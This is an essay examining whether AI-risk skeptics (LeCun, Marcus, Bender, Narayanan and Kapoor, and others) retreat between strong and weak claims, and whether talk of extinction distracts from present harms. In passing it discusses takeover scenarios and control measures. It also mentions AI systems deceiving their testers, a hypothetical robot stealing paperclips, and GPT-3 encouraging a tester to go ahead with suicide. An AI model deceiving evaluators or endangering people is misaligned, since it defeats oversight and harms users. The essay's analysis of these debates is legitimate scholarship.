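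The following month, in Seoul, he stated both theses together. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He then gave a reason that also covers future systems. He said that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and start ruling people, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

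The charge fails against LeCun on this record. He asserts the strong thesis, keeps asserting it when challenged, and gives reasons that an opponent can attack. I defend him only against this charge, because several of his reasons are poor and he keeps repeating the one about dominance without answering the best-known reply to it.

### The Munk debate

In June 2023 LeCun and Melanie Mitchell took the skeptical side in a Munk Debate, one of a series of public debates in Toronto. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark argued for it with Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton for work on deep learning.

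The motion set no date and named no type of AI, but all four speakers argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The skeptics could have won both arguments and still been wrong about the motion, since someone can think language models are a dead end and also fear whatever replaces them. The skeptics' focus on these questions looks like a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one, but a critic cannot fairly hold it against them alone. Tegmark and Bengio strayed from the motion in the same way, and Bengio came close to treating an early arrival as a condition for worrying at all.

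LeCun and his opponents also used the word "threat" differently. He suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it. Similarly, two neighbours may agree about a river, but one says it is no danger because the town is going to build a levee, and the other says it is a danger and so the town must build one. They disagree about whether the town will build the levee if nobody raises the alarm. The four debaters spent little time on the equivalent question about AI.

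Mitchell's position differed from LeCun's. She denied that there was any existential risk in the foreseeable future, which requires the limits of current systems to last that long. If the foreseeable future extends thirty years, the length of an ordinary mortgage, she would have to be confident that no line of research pursued now or taken up by the 2050s will produce dangerous AI. Her doubts about language models, however well founded, cover only one of those lines.

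### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of what current AI can do. To charge him with a motte-and-bailey, a critic would first have to show that he claims AI will not be catastrophic, and he does not make that claim in his most famous essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022).

Marcus argues there that deep learning, the technique behind language models, recognises patterns and works best when rough results are enough. OpenAI researchers had found that language models improved predictably with more data and computing power. Marcus replied that these "scaling laws" were only observations that might stop holding, that they measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that progress on some measures of truthfulness and reasoning was already faltering. The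 title is less cautious than the text, where Marcus writes that the field "may already be running into scaling limits".

His remedy was to combine deep learning with symbols, the explicit rules and representations of traditional programming. He cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He wrote that the growing interest in such hybrids made him optimistic about AI for the first time in 40 years. He thought the field had found a way past the limits, so he was not offering them as a guarantee of safety.

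The essay does not discuss catastrophic risk. The dangers it describes come from trusting systems that fail, such as a Tesla that did not recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road, or GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which told a tester posing as a patient to go ahead with suicide. In March 2023 Marcus signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He and Borella both start from AI's unreliability but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Borella expects unreliable AI to stay out of critical systems, while Marcus worries about what happens when people use it there.

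Scott Alexander's quarrel with Marcus was about capability, and his charge amounts to moving the goalposts rather than motte-and-bailey. Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and Marcus shows that it fails at something trivial and concludes that the task needs real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then succeeds at the task, Marcus finds a new failure, and the cycle repeats. Alexander retried six prompts that an early version of GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four of them clearly right.

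Marcus answered in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the goalposts had not moved, since they were all in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He granted that the models were improving but saw "zero qualitative change", because they still had no working model of the world. He also relayed a good objection from Davis that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so his test could not have detected new errors on questions the old model had answered correctly. Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis, given a day with GPT-4, would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

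Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to find some. He wanted to know why a series of models that each solved more problems than the last should stop short of human level, and Marcus had not named a kind of problem that no later model could solve. Alexander estimated a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing mistakes on practical reasoning problems.

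He also argued that a system could cause a catastrophe without true intelligence, which matters more for catastrophic risk than anything about benchmarks. Suppose a language model killed everyone, and alien archaeologists later worked out that it had only been matching patterns in what it had read about Caesar and Alexander the Great. They could deny that it was ever truly intelligent, but everyone would still be dead. Even if Marcus is entirely right about comprehension, that doesn't establish how much harm a system can do.

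Marcus has since restated the 2022 claim. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, says that "pure scaling" has failed to produce artificial general intelligence, and he told Communications of the ACM that this was what the original essay had been about. The essay does support him in part, since it called for hybrids and said that deep learning alone would not be enough. But it also suggested that the limits might be arriving already, and that suggestion has dropped out. (LeCun was among those who mocked the essay when it came out. By 2023 he was telling TIME that bigger models would not reach human intelligence.)

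The newer claim is also harder to refute. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes an interview in which Marcus says companies have surrounded their models with traditional programming since late 2023, and he counts the result as the hybrid he had recommended. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But in 2022 Marcus wanted symbols to help with the reasoning, whereas most of this infrastructure handles permissions, tools and memory, and the expertise comes from the model. If ordinary software around a model makes it a hybrid, no commercial product could count against him.

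So a critic might begin to build a charge about scaling, with "deep learning is hitting a wall" as the bailey and "scale alone won't produce general intelligence" as the motte. The critic would still need evidence that Marcus returned to the bold version after falling back. Marcus has recently emphasized money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that one can argue the technology is getting better, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. Like his earlier claims, this is not a claim about catastrophe, since a company can build something dangerous and still go bankrupt.

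### Not knowing, and who has to prove what

A skeptic need not say how long the limits will last. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can know. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that no one at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario, including extinction, "pretty unlikely".

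Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander tried three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument beyond this and rejected each.

A skeptic might argue that new inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so the starting estimate of the risk should be very low. Alexander answers that one could as easily start from the times when a more intelligent human species succeeded a less intelligent one, which died out each time. A skeptic might also argue that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. But there is no reason to think these are equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimate by listing more futures. Or a skeptic might treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares this with doctors who told the public early in the Covid pandemic that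 there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had done the studies.

His own rule for total uncertainty has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That makes extinction 50% likely if the alternatives are "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", but it also makes "everyone gets rich" 50% likely and "everyone gets poorer" 50% likely. No two of these outcomes can happen together, so the three probabilities cannot all be right. The rule depends on how one divides up the future, which was his objection to the hundred scenarios. He does not use it for AI, where he puts the risk of extinction at 33% after long thought.

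Alexander also accuses Cowen of something very like a Troll's Truism, though he doesn't use that term or "motte and bailey". He says the phrase "distant possibility" sounds like "not zero", which nobody can fault, but also conveys "don't worry about it", and that it lets Cowen avoid naming a number that would justify both.

The accusation is fair to the phrase but less fair to the essay. Cowen supports research on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and says he has funded some of it, which would be odd if he were telling readers not to worry. He also raises the obvious objection, asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. His answer, which Alexander's post does not quote, is that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long calm Americans have lived through is ending whatever they do about AI, so they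 may as well get the benefits, and that a pause would risk leaving the lead to China. This is a reason to go ahead under uncertainty, but it doesn't support the claim that things will turn out well, since a reader could accept all of it and still think extinction quite likely.

Cowen also has a reply about the burden of proof. According to the podcast description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. He has complained elsewhere that in some twenty years of discussion nobody had produced a proper model of how the catastrophe would happen. His critics pointed to several attempts, including one that traces the steps from building a powerful system, to its having the wrong goals, to irreversible damage.

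Cowen's demand is reasonable as a rule about policy, since people who want governments to restrict a technology should have to show why. But a skeptic who wins that argument has shown only that the case for catastrophe is unproven. "AI will not be catastrophic" is a further claim that needs its own support, and the size of the stakes means it needs more. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so showing that catastrophe is very unlikely may not be enough. Skeptics have grounds for distrusting this arithmetic, because with stakes that large it can make almost any invented danger look urgent. Even if they refuse to act on tiny made-up probabilities, though, they still have to argue that the probability of catastrophe is tiny.

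## From "present harms matter" to "catastrophic risk is a distraction"

A skeptic can also object to the time people spend on catastrophic risk without disputing its probability. AI already does harm. It has led to wrongful arrests, people use it to make deepfake pornography, and some of the workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Few people who fear extinction deny any of this. The dispute begins when the skeptic adds that catastrophic risk is a "distraction".

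"Distraction" can express at least four claims, and a speaker can shift from one to another while repeating the same sentence. This pair is therefore closer to Shackel's Troll's Truism than the others are, although the best-known critics of the distraction argument don't call it a motte-and-bailey.

| Name | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | AI's present harms deserve more attention. | Facts about the harms, plus a view on the odds of catastrophe if the attention is to come from there |
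| Crowding out | Attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms. | Evidence about where attention, money and lawmakers' time go |
| Diversion | Some people talk about catastrophe in order to draw attention away from present harms. | Evidence about motives |
| Dismissal | Catastrophic risk does not deserve study. | A view on how likely catastrophe is, or on whether study could help |

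A skeptic who proves that talk of extinction has crowded out some attention to present harms still has to argue that the loss wasn't worth it, which depends partly on how likely extinction is. Similarly, a fire drill takes children out of a maths lesson, but that counts against drills only if fires are extremely rare or drills don't help.

Most of these claims can be told apart by asking whether anyone should study catastrophic risk if money and attention were unlimited. People who object only that present harms should come first, or that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms, can say yes. Someone who says no is dismissing the risk and needs an argument about the risk itself.

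### Sorting the statements

Many of the statements respond to the pause letter that Marcus signed in March 2023, which came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made the crowding-out claim plainly in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, saying that the focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Someone could agree with her and still want far more research on catastrophic risks.

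Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models, went much further. They had a reason to be annoyed, since the letter cited their paper in support of a warning about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender objected that the risks they described had never been about "too powerful AI", according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. In a joint reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they argued for putting present harms first and asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. But they also openly dismissed catastrophic risk, calling the letter's "powerful digital minds" "imaginary" and writing of a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

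Their reason was that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the systems. This is a good point about whom to blame for today's harms, but it doesn't show that a future system will be harmless, since a company could be fully to blame for a catastrophe.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave more of an argument that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which makes all four claims. They wanted policymakers to look at wage theft and discrimination, complained that company research misdirects regulators, called the warnings a "maneuver", and described the idea of machines going rogue and destroying humanity as a fantasy. They supported the last claim by arguing that language models have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and that the research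 suggesting otherwise is "junk science" because outsiders can't inspect the training data.

An opponent now has plenty of evidence against the premise that AI models can't reason. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, is hard to reconcile with it. If Bender and Hanna reply that solving the puzzles isn't true reasoning, the opponent can cite Scott Alexander's alien archaeologists, for whom that distinction made no difference to the death toll.

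None of this makes them guilty of a motte-and-bailey. Bender has held the strong thesis in public for three years. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reports that in March 2023 she was telling policymakers not to waste time on "the fantasies of the techbros". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' alarms belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

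Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is harder to classify. In May 2023, Fast Company introduced an interview with her as explaining why Geoffrey Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. A month later, Context reported her view that doomsday predictions overshadow the harms AI is already doing. Both are journalists' paraphrases, and both fit either the priority claim or the crowding-out claim. In the art magazine springerin (2024), she made the diversion claim in her own words. She declined to comment on whether OpenAI's Sam Altman or any individual scientist truly fears superintelligent machines, but said "there's a clever way companies instrument these fears". This version of the diversion claim is more careful than most, because a company can exploit a fear that its staff sincerely hold.

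In the same answer, Whittaker called the fears "ghost stories". The phrase is dismissive but offers no argument, and a critic could fairly ask for one. To support the motte-and-bailey charge, though, the critic would have to find an occasion when someone challenged Whittaker on this dismissal and she answered only that present harms are real.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, tweeted that the letter raised "valid long-term concerns", but that people had repeatedly and strategically used them to divert attention from present harms. Vice also reports that he called the letter's questions, including whether to build minds that might replace us, "nonsense" and "ridiculous". A hostile reader could call the tweet his motte and these remarks his bailey. But single words quoted without their sentences are poor evidence, and a person can think a concern is valid and still find one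 way of putting it silly.

The same mixture appears in an essay Narayanan wrote that week with Sayash Kapoor, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accept "the need to think about the long-term impact of AI", but in the next sentence they complain that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen" and taken resources from real risks. They offer no evidence for this complaint, and near the end they refer to "fever dreams about AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Many readers will remember the fever dreams and forget the concession, which is a fault of emphasis. But both were in the essay from the start, so neither can be a retreat from the other.

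Two months later Narayanan co-wrote a full argument for prioritising present harms. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a response to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that people misusing AI could do anything a rogue system could, and much sooner. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the executives who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once. But if runaway AI still needed a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, as they suspected most signatories believed, then harms already happening were more urgent and easier to act on. They wrote that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it".

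The dilemma is too simple, because a danger ten years away is urgent today if the safeguards take ten years to build. But the essay's premises are all explicit, and its conclusion claims no more than they could support, so a motte-and-bailey charge would misrepresent it.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, comes closest to deserving a motte-and-bailey charge. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the group takes long-term risks seriously and only rejects AGI "as the sole focus". This is very easy to defend, because hardly anyone wants AGI to be the sole focus. But they also write of "imagined catastrophes", and end by saying that "what is at stake is not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence". Someone who took extinction seriously would think humanity's survival was one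 of the things at stake. The work they list covers election misinformation, data centres and the treatment of workers who train AI. None of it is specifically about catastrophe, although a small organisation is entitled to specialise.

Even so, this is one document, and it contains arguments as well as slogans. A motte-and-bailey charge requires a retreat, and the critic has not yet shown one. Müller and Spielkamp would be retreating if they answered a challenge to their closing line by saying they had always taken long-term risks seriously.

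### The argument premise by premise

Remarks in interviews and tweets seldom include all their premises. Swoboda and colleagues therefore reconstructed what they call the Distraction Argument from popular articles, without attributing the whole of it to anyone. (One of them, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, whose letter set off much of the quarrel.)

The argument begins with a premise about effects. Talk of existential risk is supposed to do four things:

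- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.

A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. Together, the premises imply that the talk does distract from those harms.

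Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment did rise, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and made people worry about existential risk. More investment also isn't necessarily harmful, because some of it could pay for work on present problems.

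Part of this premise comes from Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors worried mainly that the image of an all-powerful machine would push nations to compete for it, which would encourage investment and weaken the case for regulation. Investment totals reveal little about how governments reacted, so the ChatGPT explanation addresses only half of the editors' point.

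Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives are prominent, but note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, by playing down the risks. A campaign for self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but companies would run one anyway.

Both sides have little evidence about how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which shows concern about an immediate embarrassment. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. These are only two anecdotes, and a company can withdraw a faulty product and still prefer to be asked about superintelligence rather than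 wages.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. This is good evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. The veto is an odd example, however, because legislators had already spent time passing the bill, and a skeptic would count that time as lost.

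The remaining premise rests on the assumption that attention is zero-sum, so that whatever one subject gains, another loses. Swoboda and colleagues argue that this is not always true, because interest in one danger of AI may spread to others. But they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing against a system that escapes control.

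They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, and they seem right about crowding out. But none of its premises concerns the likelihood of catastrophe, so even if the argument were sound, it would not justify dismissing the risk. Its failure also doesn't weaken Bender and Hanna's position, because they think the danger is imaginary regardless of where attention goes.

### Looking for the lost attention

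In 2023 many people asserted, and many others denied, that worry about extinction was crowding out attention to present harms. Erich Grunewald, whose data Swoboda and colleagues rely on, examined five kinds of evidence from before and after that spring, when extinction became front-page news, and considered each weak on its own. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, disclosed that he is closer to the people worried about catastrophe.

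The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's order gave present harms plenty of attention, but at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk. Grunewald considered the summit weak evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, because an international meeting will naturally choose global dangers.

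The critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender, and they kept their funders. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

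Grunewald also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards, trying to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. For the other ten topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

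Search interest fell for two subjects of the dispute and rose for two of its participants. Perhaps the public quarrel made the people in it better known without drawing much attention to the issues. Four results are too few to establish that, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald warned that the model surely leaves out other causes.

Finally, Grunewald compared the debate with environmentalism. Some find the complaint about AI odd because people seldom complain that climate change distracts from the loss of habitats. Grunewald was less sure, because he suspected that such complaints do exist. He added that there might be reason to complain more often that climate change distracts from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths.

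For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

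The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. Headlines about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first study, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. In the third it rose by 0.12, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

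One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which only just missed significance after the correction. In the third study, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Every group in that study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

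This is the best available evidence against one version of crowding out, in which frightening headlines make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker against the version skeptics usually have in mind, in which the two kinds of harm compete for limited space, such as the top of a front page, because participants could rate both as very serious. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the separate ratings. Participants also saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over months of news.

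Their title makes a stronger claim than their results, which they describe in the text as no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Hedge drift also occurs among defenders of concern about extinction. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, on LessWrong, one of them cites the experiments and declares that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

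None of this research measured how legislators use their time. A survey of the public can't show whether a committee dropped a hearing on wage theft to hold one on superintelligence. The grants show that money kept coming, but not how much would have come otherwise. Foundations may also have planned some of those grants before spring 2023.

Whether warnings of extinction move people to act is a separate question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Someone who fears catastrophe could accept this and campaign on other issues.

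### Is there only so much attention?

A writer in the science magazine Undark made the skeptics' best case by arguing that society can in theory attend to both immediate and long-term concerns, but in practice "money and attention are finite". This is plainly true of a legislature, which has only so many hearings, staff and days on which to vote.

Attention is finite, but an hour spent on extinction risk might replace an hour on farm subsidies rather than an hour on AI's present harms. The skeptic needs a reason to think it replaces the latter. One plausible reason is that a newspaper may have only one reporter on AI, and a parliament may be willing to pass only one AI law.

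Müller and Spielkamp offer a more ambitious reason. They argue that some people who worry about extinction multiply even a 1% chance of it by all the generations that might follow, and get a number that no present harm can match. A funder or ministry that accepts this method will always rank discrimination and low wages below extinction. The two writers say the concerns are compatible in themselves but remain at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other".

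That fairly describes a view some philosophers hold. But a person who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% can justify a great deal of concern by counting only people who are alive now.

Müller and Spielkamp also give examples of influence. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the same movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to a senator, but to show that AI safety crowded out other issues, Müller and Spielkamp would have to say what Heinrich's office would have worked on instead.

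Scott Alexander had taken up the question in July 2021, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had described the damage AI was doing to workers and others, then concluded that people should recognise these costs and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander objected that Acemoglu had reached this conclusion without any further discussion of superintelligence. He compared it to arguing that because climate change is causing wildfires now, nobody need worry about famine in 2100. Shackel calls this kind of argument "Motte, therefore Bailey", though Alexander doesn't use the term. Acemoglu stated both theses without the premise connecting them, and didn't retreat from either.

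Some of Alexander's readers suggested that the public has a limited amount of interest in AI and that long-term risk was using it up. Alexander answered with parallels in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He wrote that nobody argues we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, because anger about one increases anger about the other. Nor does anyone tell people to stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead. If related worries reinforce each other and unrelated ones barely compete, it would be strange for near-term and long-term AI risk to be the one pair that competes.

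Alexander made a partial exception for money. If a charity has a fixed budget for disability, a grant for research on cures may well reduce what it spends on supporting disabled people. But the money for long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. If they stopped funding that work, Alexander wrote, the fund would probably turn to pandemics or nuclear war and Musk to some other interest, and neither would give the money to people working on algorithmic bias.

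That was a strong reply in 2021, but it has weakened since. The British government now backs a large alignment project, together with other governments, companies and philanthropists. A government, unlike Musk, could easily spend the same money investigating discrimination.

Alexander was also wrong that nobody makes such comparisons. Early in 2020, some commentators told the public to stop panicking about a new coronavirus and worry about flu, because they thought the coronavirus would be a minor threat. If they had expected a pandemic, it would have made no sense to call it a distraction from flu.

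Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is very worried about extinction from AI, thinks Alexander missed the real competition, which is over status. The people who complain about police incompetence also complain about police corruption, so publicity for one cause helps the other. In AI, extinction risk and present harms have different champions, who mostly distrust each other. If governments act on extinction risk, they imply that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right and Timnit Gebru wrong, and people may then take Gebru less seriously on bias too. Byrnes compares this to an American on the left who calls the war on drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction. He advises his own side never to ask for work on extinction "instead of" work on present harms.

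This explains the bitterness of the dispute better than competition for limited press coverage does, but it is a guess about motives, and Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone consciously thinks this way. One reader gave him a more charitable explanation, using an analogy. If newspapers were suddenly full of fears that demons were possessing police officers, someone who had spent years campaigning against police corruption would rightly call the demons a distraction.

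A skeptic who believes that AI takeover is a fantasy is in much the same position as the campaigner, and we don't need status anxiety to explain the irritation. But the campaigner is right only because there are no demons. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan can ask for different priorities while admitting that the extreme risks may be real. Anyone who wants lawmakers to ignore those risks has to show that they are as unreal as the demons, which measurements of attention cannot show.

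## What "AI as normal technology" claims and what it is said to imply

In April 2025, two years after complaining about "sci-fi worries", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their view of AI's future in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It became one of the two most widely discussed accounts of where AI is going, though many people know its title better than its argument.

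"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "normal" to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. A normal technology in this sense can still transform the world, as electricity and the internet did. The paper offers the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat AI. Someone can accept one of these without the others. For example, today's AI may behave like ordinary software while its successors don't, and a government may sensibly prepare for a future that it considers unlikely.

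### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's route from laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. For adoption to grow into diffusion, firms may have to reorganise and legislatures may have to change the law. For example, one company trains a new language model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms gradually come to rely on the tool.

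"AI as Normal Technology" argues that something limits the speed of every stage of AI's development and adoption. Developers can improve a product quickly only where mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because they had to make each round safe enough for real roads.

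Adoption is slow where errors hurt people. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Organisations also change slowly. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little by swapping one source of power for another. The gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, and hired and trained workers differently.

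Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. Borella's reassurance, by contrast, depends on the limits of language models. Interest in the essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), telling their new sympathisers that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the thesis.

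The evidence on speed is mixed, partly because people measure different things. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Radiology also supports the essay's view. In Prospect in 2025, Ethan Zuckerman recalled Geoffrey Hinton saying nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton said this.

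### What they conclude about catastrophe

The essay's argument about safety is largely separate from this. It begins with superintelligence, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually understood. They deny that intelligence is a single scale on which one can rank species and machines. They also think that human ability includes the tools people use, and that AI is therefore not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with its help.

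This is only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They also restate the fear without the word "superintelligence": AI becomes more capable, its capabilities give it more power, and people lose control of it. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think people who fear superintelligence rely on alignment because they have given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining that power, through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires.

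Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear that machines will take instructions too literally with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A system that deceives its testers could pass such trials, and they acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. But they regard that as an engineering problem and say AI can help solve it by detecting deception.

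Finally, they tell policymakers to reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that such rules are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone. They prefer "resilience", or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

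### The case for a charge, and the defence

A critic could base a good motte-and-bailey charge on the guide's own words. The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that a long chain of events connects better AI to its effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to intervene. It calls this "a very weak claim" and says that it strikes many readers as almost tautological. It also says that anyone who shares this understanding subscribes to the normal technology thesis.

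But the same guide lists among their basic premises that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and adds that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Both are strong claims. By the guide's test, a hospital manager who knows from experience that new software takes years to change a hospital already accepts the thesis. That manager may not expect its authors to also oppose licences for the most powerful models.

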